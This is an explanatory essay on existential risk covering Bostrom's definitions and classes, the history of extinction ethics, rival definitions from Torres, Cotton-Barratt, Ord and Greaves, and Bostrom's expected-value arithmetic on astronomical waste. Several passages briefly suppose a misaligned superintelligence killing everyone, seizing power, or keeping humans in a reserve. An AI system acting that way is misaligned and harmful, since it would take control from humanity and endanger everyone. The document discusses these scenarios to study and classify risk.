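# Existential risk: Bostrom's definition and the expected-value case for reducing the chance of extinction

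## How extinction became a moral question, and the ideas needed to discuss it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for desirable development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper. If such an event happens, it is called an existential catastrophe. Examples would be a nuclear war that killed everyone, or a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors' descendants never recovered. Some existential risks come from nature, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but researchers in the field mostly think the larger ones come from human activity, such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence.

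Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be a disaster, but people disagree about how much worse it would be than a disaster that kills billions and leaves some survivors. They therefore also disagree about how much effort should go into preventing it, compared with reducing poverty, disease or ordinary war. Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that anyone who acts out of impersonal concern for humankind should treat reducing existential risk as a dominant consideration. Critics have challenged most of the steps in his reasoning, including the claim that a future without people is a loss at all and the probabilities the argument relies on.

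### Terms

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a health ministry can pay for one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 4 lives. The second has a 1% chance of saving 500 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The second programme's expected value is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 0 = 5 lives, so a ministry that goes by expected value alone will choose it, even though it will almost certainly save no one. Much of the case for reducing existential risk uses this reasoning, with far smaller probabilities and far larger numbers of lives.

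It also matters whether a reduction in risk is absolute or relative. An absolute reduction is measured in percentage points, so a one-point reduction lowers a 20% risk to 19%. A relative reduction is a fraction of the starting risk, so a 1% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 19.8%. The absolute reduction equals the relative reduction multiplied by the starting risk.

Relative and absolute reductions in risk can differ greatly. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and the part that comes from nuclear war at one in a thousand. Halving the total would remove more than 8 percentage points of risk, while halving the nuclear part would remove 0.05 of a point. Both are 50% relative reductions, but the first is over 160 times larger in absolute terms. An absolute cut of one point raises the chance of survival by the same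 amount whatever the starting risk, but a given relative cut raises it less when the risk is smaller. So two people can agree that a programme would remove 1% of the risk and still disagree about whether it achieves much, because they disagree about how large the risk was.

Moral views also differ on whose lives count. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. On this view, a new person with a good life makes the world better, and an empty future is worse by the value of all the good lives it lacks. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so the absence of future people does not in itself make an outcome worse. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by Beard and Torres (2024), quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's version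 of this idea: utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. People often hold it alongside total utilitarianism, but they can hold it for other reasons.

### From the bomb to the unborn

Stories about the end of the world are very old, but in most of them a god ends it and some kind of life continues elsewhere. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the historian distinguishes apocalypse, in which humanity is judged, from extinction, after which the universe continues with nobody left to judge anything. According to Beard and Torres, most scientists didn't accept that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to extinct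 mammoths and mastodons. In 1874 the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the end of humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view", although nobody then had the means to commit it.

That seemed as if it might change in 1942, when physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether the heat of an explosion could start nuclear fusion in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalls that Edward Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose calculations resolved it. The reaction would die out because hot air radiates energy away faster than the fusion of nitrogen could replace it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists already knew ignition was impossible by the first bomb test, on July 16, 1945, and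 that Enrico Fermi was joking when he offered bets on whether the test would wipe out all life on Earth. Calculation could not settle how small a chance of ignition would have been acceptable, since that depends on how bad it would be to lose everything.

The hydrogen bomb revived the worry, and this time no calculation dismissed it. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists issued a manifesto warning that "a war with H-bombs might possibly put an end to the human race". They feared that radioactive particles would spread far beyond the targets, and they described sudden death for a minority and slow disease for everyone else. The horror they described was in how people would die. Two decades later the astronomer Ernst Öpik, whom Hear This Idea quotes, also counted the people who would never be born, the "thousands of future generations which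 never will behold the light of day".

The journalist Jonathan Schell most clearly separated the deaths of living people from the loss of future generations. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he asked readers to picture two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills most people on Earth, but a few million survive and may one day repopulate it. In the other, a substance escapes into the environment and sterilises everyone without doing other harm, so nobody dies early and humanity eventually dies out. Schell called the cancellation of all future generations a distinct loss, "in a sense even huger" than the deaths, and feared that people stunned by the thought of billions of deaths would fail to notice it.

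Schell was less sure who suffers this loss. The unborn are not yet persons, so it is odd to speak of a crime against them. He drew part of his answer from the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of a "common world", which consists of the institutions, sciences, arts and cities that people enter at birth and leave behind at death. People now alive already have a share in that world, and extinction would destroy it. They therefore have a stake in the survival of the species, whether or not possible people count as victims.

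Schell's argument was weaker on probability. Schell granted that there might be no war, that the combatants might hold back some of their weapons, and that the environment might prove resilient. (The theory that nuclear war would destroy the ozone layer, on which the book relied heavily, has not held up, as The New York Review of Books points out.) Schell nevertheless concluded that people must act as though extinction were certain to follow, because the stake is infinite and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". But if the loss is infinite, a one-in-two chance of it and a one-in-a-billion chance have the same infinite expected loss, and halving the danger does not reduce it. A government that took the formula literally could never tell which danger to deal with first.

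A year later the astronomer Carl Sagan replaced the infinity with a number. He and four colleagues had calculated that soot and dust from a nuclear war could block sunlight for months and cause a deep freeze, and 40 biologists who reviewed the work judged that they could not exclude human extinction. Some people replied that this made little moral difference, because earlier estimates already had several hundred million people dying, and the death of everybody was only about ten times worse. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, answered that this comparison left out the people who would never be born, who made up most of the loss. If the population stays constant, people live about 100 years, and humanity lasts ten million years, which is roughly typical for a successful species, then some 500 trillion people are still to come. That figure implies about five billion people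 alive at a time, over 100,000 successive lifetimes. By that measure extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions.

Because Sagan's estimate is finite, it can be used in an expected-value calculation. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand, the expected loss on his figures would be 500 billion lives, around a hundred times the number of people alive at the time. The estimate is cautious in assuming that the population stays constant, but generous in assuming that nothing else would cause human extinction for ten million years. Sagan also mentioned culture, science and the significance of ancestors' lives as other measures of what extinction would destroy.

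The comparison that philosophers still argue about comes from the last pages of Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. Derek Parfit asked readers to rank three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people now alive
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before it, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war. If only deaths count, they are right, because 99 times as many people die in going from peace to the 99% war as in going from there to the total war. But Parfit held that the difference between the 99% war and the total war is "very much greater".

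The reason is what the surviving 1% could go on to do. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If humanity survives, its history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole. Parfit compared that possible whole to a day of which only a fraction of a second has passed. His arithmetic is right, since 5,000 years out of a billion correspond to about 0.4 seconds out of 24 hours. The rest of that day is still possible after a war that kills 99% of people, but not after one that kills everyone.

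Parfit thought that two very different groups would accept this. Classical utilitarians would, because extinction removes a vast sum of possible happiness. So would people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, because the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. The agreement matters because classical utilitarianism has a well-known problem. Parfit argued in the same book that it implies the "Repugnant Conclusion": an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are all excellent. A reader who rejects adding up happiness for that reason can still think that losing the last 1% of humanity is the greater loss.

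Someone with a person-affecting view can disagree with both groups, since the people who would have lived during the billion years will never exist to be worse off. Parfit never accepted this objection. Parfit (2017) discusses principles on which an outcome without people could not be worse, because there would be nobody for whom it was worse. He calls these principles "deeply mistaken", given what later generations might achieve on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy.

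By the 1990s the list of dangers had grown well beyond nuclear war. In *The end is nigh*, John Leslie (1996), a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, named biological weapons, ozone loss, runaway warming, accidents in high-energy physics, self-replicating nanomachines and computers that might replace people altogether. He first guessed from these dangers that humanity had about a 5% chance of dying out within five centuries. He then raised the figure to 40% because of the "doomsday argument", which he credits to the cosmologist Brandon Carter.

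The doomsday argument starts from where people alive today fall in the sequence of all humans, past and future. If humanity ends soon, their position is fairly ordinary, since roughly one in ten of all humans so far are alive now. If humanity lasts for many more centuries or spreads through the galaxy, they belong to a very small early fraction of all humans, perhaps one in 10,000. Evidence favours the hypothesis that makes it less surprising, so Leslie took this position as evidence that humanity will end soon.

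By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, moving from 5% to 40% means treating that evidence as about 13 times more likely if doom comes soon than if it doesn't. Leslie's own illustration, which compares one in ten with one in 10,000, would make it 1,000 times more likely and raise the risk to about 98%, so the 40% must include a heavy discount. The estimate also varied, since Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of Leslie's book, quotes a chance of survival "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of 30%. A reviewer in the London Review of Books found the book more interesting for what it shows about how people go wrong with probability than for its forecast.

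Leslie also complained that many other philosophers treated ethics as a way of reducing conflict between whatever people happen to exist, and taught that merely possible people can have no right to be born. On such theories, the end of all intelligent life would be no tragedy. Leslie counted these doctrines, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers", as one more threat to human survival.

### What was missing in 2001

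Schell's and Parfit's comparisons both depend on what the survivors do next. Parfit's war that kills 99% of people is so much better than the one that kills everyone only if the remaining 1% can rebuild. If they never did, and their descendants scraped by among the ruins for a million years, humanity would not be extinct, but most of what Parfit thought valuable about the future would be lost. The same would be true if a world government permanently stopped all progress. In 2001 there was no established name for the class of events that includes both extinction and these outcomes. Scientists who warned of global catastrophe had mostly studied one danger at a time, and even Leslie, who considered many dangers together, was asking about the survival of the species. As late as 2013, Bostrom remarked that most discussion had dealt with extinction alone.

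There was also no rule for ranking these dangers against other problems. Schell treated the stakes of extinction as infinite, which makes every possible route to it equally urgent. Sagan's million-to-one ratio compares two sizes of war, and doesn't help someone choose between a programme that slightly reduces a large risk of extinction and one that would certainly save a million people from disease. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed a definition wide enough to cover extinction and comparably permanent losses, and a rule of thumb called maxipok, which says to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

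## What Bostrom's definition includes and leaves out

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly the outcome would affect each member of the group, which can be endurable or terminal. This gives six kinds of risk. Among his examples of personal risks, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. Among the local ones, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

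Bostrom uses "terminal" to cover more than death. His examples for a single person include a life sentence in prison and permanent severe brain injury. Humanity could likewise die out, or it could survive in a condition from which it never recovers. He therefore defines an existential risk as one that, if it happened, would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could recover from either.

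Bostrom then divides existential risks into four classes, with names that echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the four are defined using posthumanity, his term for a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than people have now.

- A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that ends intelligent life. The release of an engineered virus might be one.
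- A crunch leaves people alive but permanently stops them from becoming posthuman. Civilisation might collapse, for example, and fail to rebuild because earlier generations had used up the coal and oil that were easy to reach.
- A shriek is a posthuman world that contains only a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. One egoistic mind might copy itself into a computer, make itself vastly more intelligent and then run everything to suit itself.
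- A whimper is a posthuman civilisation that gradually loses what people value. Bostrom imagines computer minds that copy themselves and compete for resources, so that those which spend everything on growth crowd out those which keep some time for hobbies.

The same cause can lead to more than one class of existential disaster. A badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) causes a bang if it kills everyone and a shriek if it takes over and pursues its faulty goals.

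### The 2013 revision

The original grid had no measure of time, which made ageing hard to classify. Ageing affects everybody and kills everybody who doesn't die of something else first, so it seems to belong in the box for global and terminal risks, even though it has never threatened the future of the species. According to Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, this problem prompted Bostrom to expand the grid in 2008.

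By 2013 Bostrom had five levels of scope: personal, local, global, trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). He also had three levels of severity, which were imperceptible, endurable and crushing. Existential risks were now those that are at least crushing and pan-generational. The loss of one hair is personal and imperceptible. Ageing is crushing but only trans-generational. A brief world tyranny is also crushing, but it ends too soon to be existential. Excluding it for its short duration is more natural than the 2002 treatment, which could exclude a ten-year tyranny only by calling it endurable.

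Torres objects that the scale of scope still mixes space with time. A harmful inherited mutation may affect one person at any given moment but persist among descendants for centuries, so it is both personal and trans-generational. The criticism is fair, but it has little effect on the existential category, since anything that crushes all future generations is at the top of both scales.

Bostrom also redefined an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". The word "desirable" rules out the silly reading that humanity loses something when it loses its potential for atrocities. The word "premature" is there because humanity will eventually end whatever anyone does. Bostrom had already said in 2002 that running out of usable energy in the far future shouldn't count, and the new wording makes this part of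 the definition.

Bostrom counts extinction as premature if it comes before technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly achieve. Such a civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and run conscious minds on computers. It counts as mature even if it does none of these things, as long as it could develop the means quickly and easily.

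The four new classes follow from this idea. Human extinction covers any premature end, fast or slow, whereas a bang had to be sudden. Permanent stagnation means people survive but never reach technological maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can feasibly put this right. Bostrom's example is a rich and capable civilisation of machines with no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth. In subsequent ruination, a civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them, perhaps to hostile aliens. He lists this last class mostly for completeness, since people today can do little about it except reach maturity in good condition.

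Bostrom's 2013 classification splits the 2002 category of whimpers in two. Alien conquest now counts as subsequent ruination, while a future in which growth slowly displaces everything else counts as flawed realisation, because the flaw was there from the start. The larger change is that technological maturity replaces posthumanity as the standard. A crunch in the 2002 scheme meant that people never became a different sort of being, whereas stagnation in the 2013 scheme means that they never gain certain capabilities, regardless of how they would use them.

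### What the words cover

In these definitions, "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the species *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom takes "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. If people evolved or engineered themselves into something that could no longer breed with present humans, that need not be a catastrophe. He adds that it might be a catastrophe to permanently prevent any such transformation.

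If humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth a hundred million years later, Earth-originating intelligent life would still have a future. Bostrom nevertheless counts human extinction in this case as a catastrophe, because a successor species is far from certain to appear and might lack the qualities that people have reason to value.

A risk can also be existential when the disaster is physically impossible, if the people deciding can't rule it out. Bostrom calls the first atomic explosion the first human-made existential risk, even though it could never have ignited the atmosphere. He later compared this to entering a cave that might contain a hungry lion, which is unsafe for anyone who can't tell whether the lion is there. An existential risk in this sense can therefore appear or disappear as the evidence changes. If physicists had ruled out ignition by July 1945,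 as Inside Science reports, then by Bostrom's own standard the risk existed in 1942, when they first asked the question, but had largely disappeared by the time of the test.

Two of the 2013 classes, extinction and stagnation, are descriptive, since an observer could establish them from facts about population and technology alone. The other two are evaluative, since calling a future dismally flawed or ruined also requires a view about what makes a future good. Bostrom accepts this and points out that some of these judgements are easy. Hardly anyone would defend a future in which a few people live miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology lies unused.

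Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, an existential catastrophe need not be bad. In 2002 he had written that if it were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, then collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. The 2013 definition counts every premature extinction, including any that some moral theory would regard as benign, and one catastrophe could be welcome if it prevented a worse one. The later position is more useful, because pessimists and optimists can agree on what the term covers while disagreeing about whether to prevent it. But it also means that the reason to prevent an existential catastrophe has to come from a separate claim about value, because the definition alone doesn't supply one.

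Finally, under Bostrom's definition, failure to develop technology is itself an existential catastrophe. Bostrom therefore wrote in 2002 that without technology, the chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil. A government that gave up all dangerous research for ever would remove some routes to extinction but guarantee stagnation. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked, gives this as one reason not to stop technological progress in general, but says it makes sense to stop or delay particular technologies such as biological weapons.

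### Five cases

A world tyranny that nobody can overthrow is permanent stagnation if it halts technological progress, and a flawed realisation if it has mature technology and uses it to keep most people wretched. In either case, it is an existential catastrophe from the day it becomes irreversible, even if its subjects live on for thousands of years. This classification depends on the regime being permanent, which the people living under it may have no way of knowing.

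The second case is the replacement of humans by conscious machines. By Bostrom's definition this isn't necessarily a catastrophe, although it would be if the machines' lives were far worse than human lives. The case is harder if the replacement is violent. Torres imagines that someone copies the brain of a religious extremist into a computer. The copies multiply, make themselves superintelligent, kill every human, and then settle the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and arguably fulfilled its potential, so Torres concludes that no existential catastrophe has occurred.

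Bostrom described a similar case in 2002, that of an egoistic uploaded mind, and called it a shriek because one mind's preferences had narrowed the future. If the killers' future is varied and good enough, that reason no longer applies, and the murder of everyone alive does not affect the classification. Most readers will find that hard to accept, and Torres is right to press the point.

In the third case an AI holds all power and keeps humans alive. Bostrom's 2002 paper has a footnote on a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. The outcome is a shriek if the AI is advanced enough to count as a form of posthumanity. In the 2013 scheme it would be a flawed realisation if the AI's rule wastes most of the future's potential value. An AI that kept a few thousand people comfortable in a reserve and did nothing else of value would meet that condition. One that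 gave vast numbers of people excellent lives might not. Bostrom mentions a "friendly superintelligence" as one acceptable form of world government. People's loss of control over their own affairs counts only to the extent that self-government is part of what makes a future valuable.

The simplest case that Bostrom's definition leaves out is extinction after humanity has fulfilled its potential. If people die out when the universe runs down, having first realised a reasonably large part of what they could, Bostrom calls the outcome an "existential success". Reaching technological maturity is not enough, because a civilisation that destroyed itself a day later would still have suffered an existential catastrophe. It would clearly belong to Bostrom's class of subsequent ruination rather than human extinction.

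The last case is a contented society that never advances. If people lived in peace and reasonable comfort for a billion years with roughly present technology, at the population Sagan assumed, there would be some 50 quadrillion lives, a hundred times as many as he thought extinction would prevent. Under Bostrom's definition this is still an existential catastrophe, however happy the people are, because humanity never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom describes stagnation as comparable in seriousness to extinction because he measures both against what a mature civilisation could achieve, and 50 quadrillion good lives may be a small fraction of that.

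### Rival definitions

Torres would keep the idea of a global, lasting and terminal disaster, but would require it to strike either the present population or any future population "that we care about". This definition covers the extremist's copies, because they destroy people alive now. It also allows for humans to evolve peacefully into wiser successors. The contented society no longer counts as a catastrophe, because nobody dies early and nobody's quality of life falls.

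The word "we" causes a problem in Torres's proposal, because a generation that cared about no one after itself would face fewer existential risks merely by not caring. Torres also drops the requirement that extinction be premature, so the end of a civilisation that had achieved everything it could would still count as an existential catastrophe. Torres offered the proposal only as a starting point, and it mostly shows how much Bostrom's definition depends on the word "desirable".

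Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, give two examples of tyranny. In the first, a regime that nobody can escape rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano blocks farming and the last humans die. If "existential catastrophe" just meant extinction, the eruption would be the catastrophe, although most of the damage happened when the regime took over. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe. His definition is harder to apply to the second example, which is the same regime with a slight chance of escape. Denying that this takeover is a catastrophe seems wrong, since people have nearly the same reasons to prevent it. But if it is a catastrophe and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent, and his definition requires a permanent loss.

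Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, a future under tyranny is worth nothing, and the chance of a free future is 80%. The expected value is 80. If a regime then takes power and leaves only a 1% chance of escape to a free future, the expected value falls to 1. The takeover is a catastrophe because it destroys 79 of the 80 units, even if people later escape. Their escape would be the opposite, a large gain in expected value, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe. The origin of life was probably also an existential eucatastrophe.

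If the regime instead eliminates the last chance of escape, the expected value drops from 1 to 0. This is a second existential catastrophe because it removes all the expected value that was left, but the loss is 1/79 as large as the first. Two existential catastrophes are therefore not necessarily equally bad under this definition.

Five years later, in *The Precipice*, Ord went back to the older idea and defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He doesn't mention extinction separately, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. By "humanity" he means roughly what Bostrom meant, and he also requires the loss to be permanent. The shorter wording is easier to remember, but it makes the whole definition depend on what "potential" means.

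Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers three meanings of humanity's "potential". One is the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, a tyranny with a 1% chance of escape would leave humanity's potential intact, because the best future would still be possible. Even extinction might leave it intact, since it is physically possible for an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation to recreate everyone. Another meaning is the expected value of the future if humanity acted as well as it could from now on. But many catastrophes are catastrophes because people won't act well, and this reading assumes that they will.

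The remaining answer is that potential is expected value, which takes the likelihood of each future into account. Greaves concludes that it is clearer to say so, and prefers to define an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the "permanent loss" of much of the "expected value of humanity". The words "of humanity" are needed because the universe may contain happy aliens. If their lives counted, human extinction might destroy only a tiny fraction of the total expected value. Greaves therefore measures the loss against the expected value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

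Expected value depends on somebody's probabilities, which bad news can change. Suppose a tyranny has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, while its subjects reasonably think they have a 90% chance of overthrowing it. When they learn the truth, their estimate falls to zero. If a catastrophe were any event that lowers expected value once people take it into account, learning the truth would be a catastrophe. Greaves wants to say that the catastrophe was the permanent takeover. So the definition has to count only what an event would cause, which excludes the discovery because it only reveals that the tyranny is permanent.

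"Permanent" excludes another odd case, in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. The harm could equal that of extinction, but Greaves thinks a definition may reasonably leave this case out to focus on realistic dangers. If the word is put back and means that the loss actually lasts forever, an unlikely escape from tyranny would mean that there had been no catastrophe, which is the result Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted to avoid. "Permanent" therefore has to mean that the loss looks permanent on the evidence available at the time.

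The table applies these definitions to the five cases. Where a cell depends on a further judgement, it names the judgement.

| Case | Bostrom, 2013 | Torres | Loss of expected value | Ord's "potential" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent world tyranny | Yes | Yes | Yes, even with a slight chance of escape | Yes |
| Replacement by conscious machines | Only if their future is dismal | Yes if they kill people now alive | Depends on the value of their lives | Depends on whether they carry on humanity's potential |
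| An AI holds all power and keeps humans alive | Only if most possible value is lost | Only if life becomes much worse | Depends on how good a future people had expected | Depends on whether humanity could still flourish |
| Extinction after potential is fulfilled | No | Yes, on the wording | Only if it comes sooner than expected | No |
| A contented society that never advances | Yes | No | Depends on whether an event ended better prospects | Left open |

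The fourth row shows a weakness in using fractions. Suppose a civilisation has lived for trillions of years, has done everything it wanted to do, and expects to run out of energy in a year, but an accident kills it today. The accident destroys all of its remaining expected value, so it meets the definition of an existential catastrophe, although almost nothing is lost. Bostrom's word "premature" handles this case better.

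The disagreement in the last row is about what to compare the future with. Bostrom compares it with the best that humanity could feasibly reach, so failing to advance is as much a catastrophe as collapsing. Under the expected-value approach, the comparison is with what was likely anyway, so the contented society has lost nothing if nobody ever had much chance of advancing beyond present technology.

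The expected-value version uses extinction as its benchmark, so, as Greaves acknowledges, it picks out terrible events only if premature extinction would itself be terrible. This works badly for people who think extinction would be no great loss. They may still dread a permanent tyranny, and they would need a different benchmark. Bostrom's descriptive classes don't have this problem.

### Does "potential" assume a transhumanist ideal?

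Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable for people to move beyond their present biology to gain longer lives, greater intelligence and new kinds of experience. Someone who thinks humanity would be at its best as hunter-gatherers has a very different idea of its potential, and Torres argues that no facts could settle the dispute.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, go much further, arguing that the field's standard definitions belong to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism, and that few people hold all three. Part of their evidence is a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men and whose median age was in the early thirties. Because the survey covered only members, it doesn't show how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if someone explained them,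 and Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows. They also grant that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry about letting a small group decide, based on its own values, which risks everyone else should run.

The wording of Bostrom's papers supports Cremer and Kemp better than the survey does. His 2002 paper defined a crunch as a failure to become posthuman. The 2013 version no longer requires anyone to change their biology, but it still counts the contented society as a catastrophe, along with a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find it strange to group the two, which seems likely.

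Bostrom replies, without relying on transhumanism, that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, so they should keep their options open until they understand more. A technologically mature civilisation could still choose to live simply, but a society that has lost the ability to advance can't later decide to. This is a good argument against irreversible collapse and tyrannies that forbid progress.

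The need to keep options open doesn't cover everything Bostrom calls stagnation. Each generation of the contented society might discuss whether to develop further, be free and able to do so, and decide against it. After a billion years, the society would have stagnated by the 2013 definition because it had never reached technological maturity, yet it would have lost no options until the sun grew too hot. Calling that outcome a catastrophe requires believing that the people chose wrongly and lost a great deal by it, and the need to keep options open can't establish that. Here the definition does depend on a contested ideal, though a total utilitarian with no interest in enhancing anyone could share it, because a mature civilisation could support far more good lives.

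Ord tries to avoid the dispute by leaving potential undefined. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then take as long as it needs to decide what future it wants, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They exaggerate the problem a little because, as they accept, an asteroid that killed everyone would end every plan anyone might have. Their objection is stronger when safety measures themselves rule out some futures. A worldwide surveillance system might prevent an engineered plague but also make a tyranny permanent, and people can't weigh those outcomes without deciding how bad each would be. Cremer and Kemp add that Ord isn't fully neutral, because he treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe without explaining why it must be one.

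Cremer and Kemp propose studying the probability of extinction and of global catastrophe separately from the ethics of either. Researchers could then estimate the chance that a disease kills everyone without first agreeing on what humanity is for. That would make the estimates clearer, but a field that studied only extinction would leave out the tyranny that ruins humanity thousands of years before a volcano kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a list of non-extinction disasters might begin with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. Such a list would surely include permanent tyranny but not the contented society.

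The definition also affects what an estimate of existential risk measures. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, when it also includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia. Someone who thinks only some of these outcomes would be disastrous needs to exclude the others from the estimate before multiplying it by the value of the future.

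## The argument that tiny reductions in risk have enormous value

Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk grew out of the question of how much humanity loses by delaying space settlement. Almost all of the energy from stars goes to waste, but a civilisation with very advanced technology could use it to support enormous numbers of people. Humanity permanently loses a year's worth of this energy for each year it takes to develop that technology and settle other star systems. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives the lost energy could have supported.

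The numbers are easiest to follow as powers of ten. 10¹³ is a 1 followed by 13 zeros, or ten trillion, and 10⁻⁸ is one part in a hundred million. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing means subtracting them.

### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom's calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ stars. He borrows an estimate that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so one star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds and the whole supercluster could run 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

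This estimate assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences like a person's. Bostrom gives a second estimate for readers who doubt that, in which everyone is biological and each star supports 10¹⁰ people. The supercluster then holds 10²³ people at a time, and over 10¹³ lives are lost for each second of delay. He also mentions a much higher figure, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but sets it aside because it assumes that people could use all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

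### Why safety matters more than speed

Bostrom concludes from these figures that utilitarians should care more about whether humanity survives to settle space than about how soon it does. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add more lives than any charity has ever saved, but a faster route is only worth taking if humanity survives it. People today could change the date of settlement by years or decades at most, while galaxies last for billions of years, so extinction would lose far more than delay.

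He puts the trade-off in one sentence: cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the working, but it is short. Suppose that a settled civilisation would last a billion years and produce the same value in each of them, and call the chance of getting there *p*. A safety programme raises *p* by 0.01 but delays settlement by *d* years. The programme breaks even when

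(*p* + 0.01) × (1 billion − *d*) = *p* × 1 billion,

which gives *d* = 10 million ÷ (*p* + 0.01). A probability can't exceed 1, so the break-even delay is at least 10 million years. If the chance of success was 49% to begin with, it is 20 million years, and a civilisation that lasts five times as long can afford five times the delay.

The same calculation shows that settling space sooner justifies very little added risk. Settling it ten years earlier adds one hundred-millionth to a billion-year future, so it isn't worth doing if it raises existential risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

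The number of lives per second cancels out of this comparison because it multiplies both sides. Safety therefore matters more than speed whether or not computers can be conscious, and whether a star supports 10¹⁰ people or 10²⁵ minds. The result does depend on a very long future and a reason to care about the people in it. For standard utilitarians, Bostrom says, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He reaches a more mixed conclusion for a utilitarian who counts only people now alive, since those people may die while they wait.

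### The sums of 2013

To compare reducing existential risk with ordinary good deeds such as treating malaria, and not just with speeding up technological development, Bostrom needed to estimate how much life the future could contain. His 2013 paper gives three estimates.

The smallest estimate assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at any one time, there would be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. A billion people is well below the present population, so this part of the estimate is cautious.

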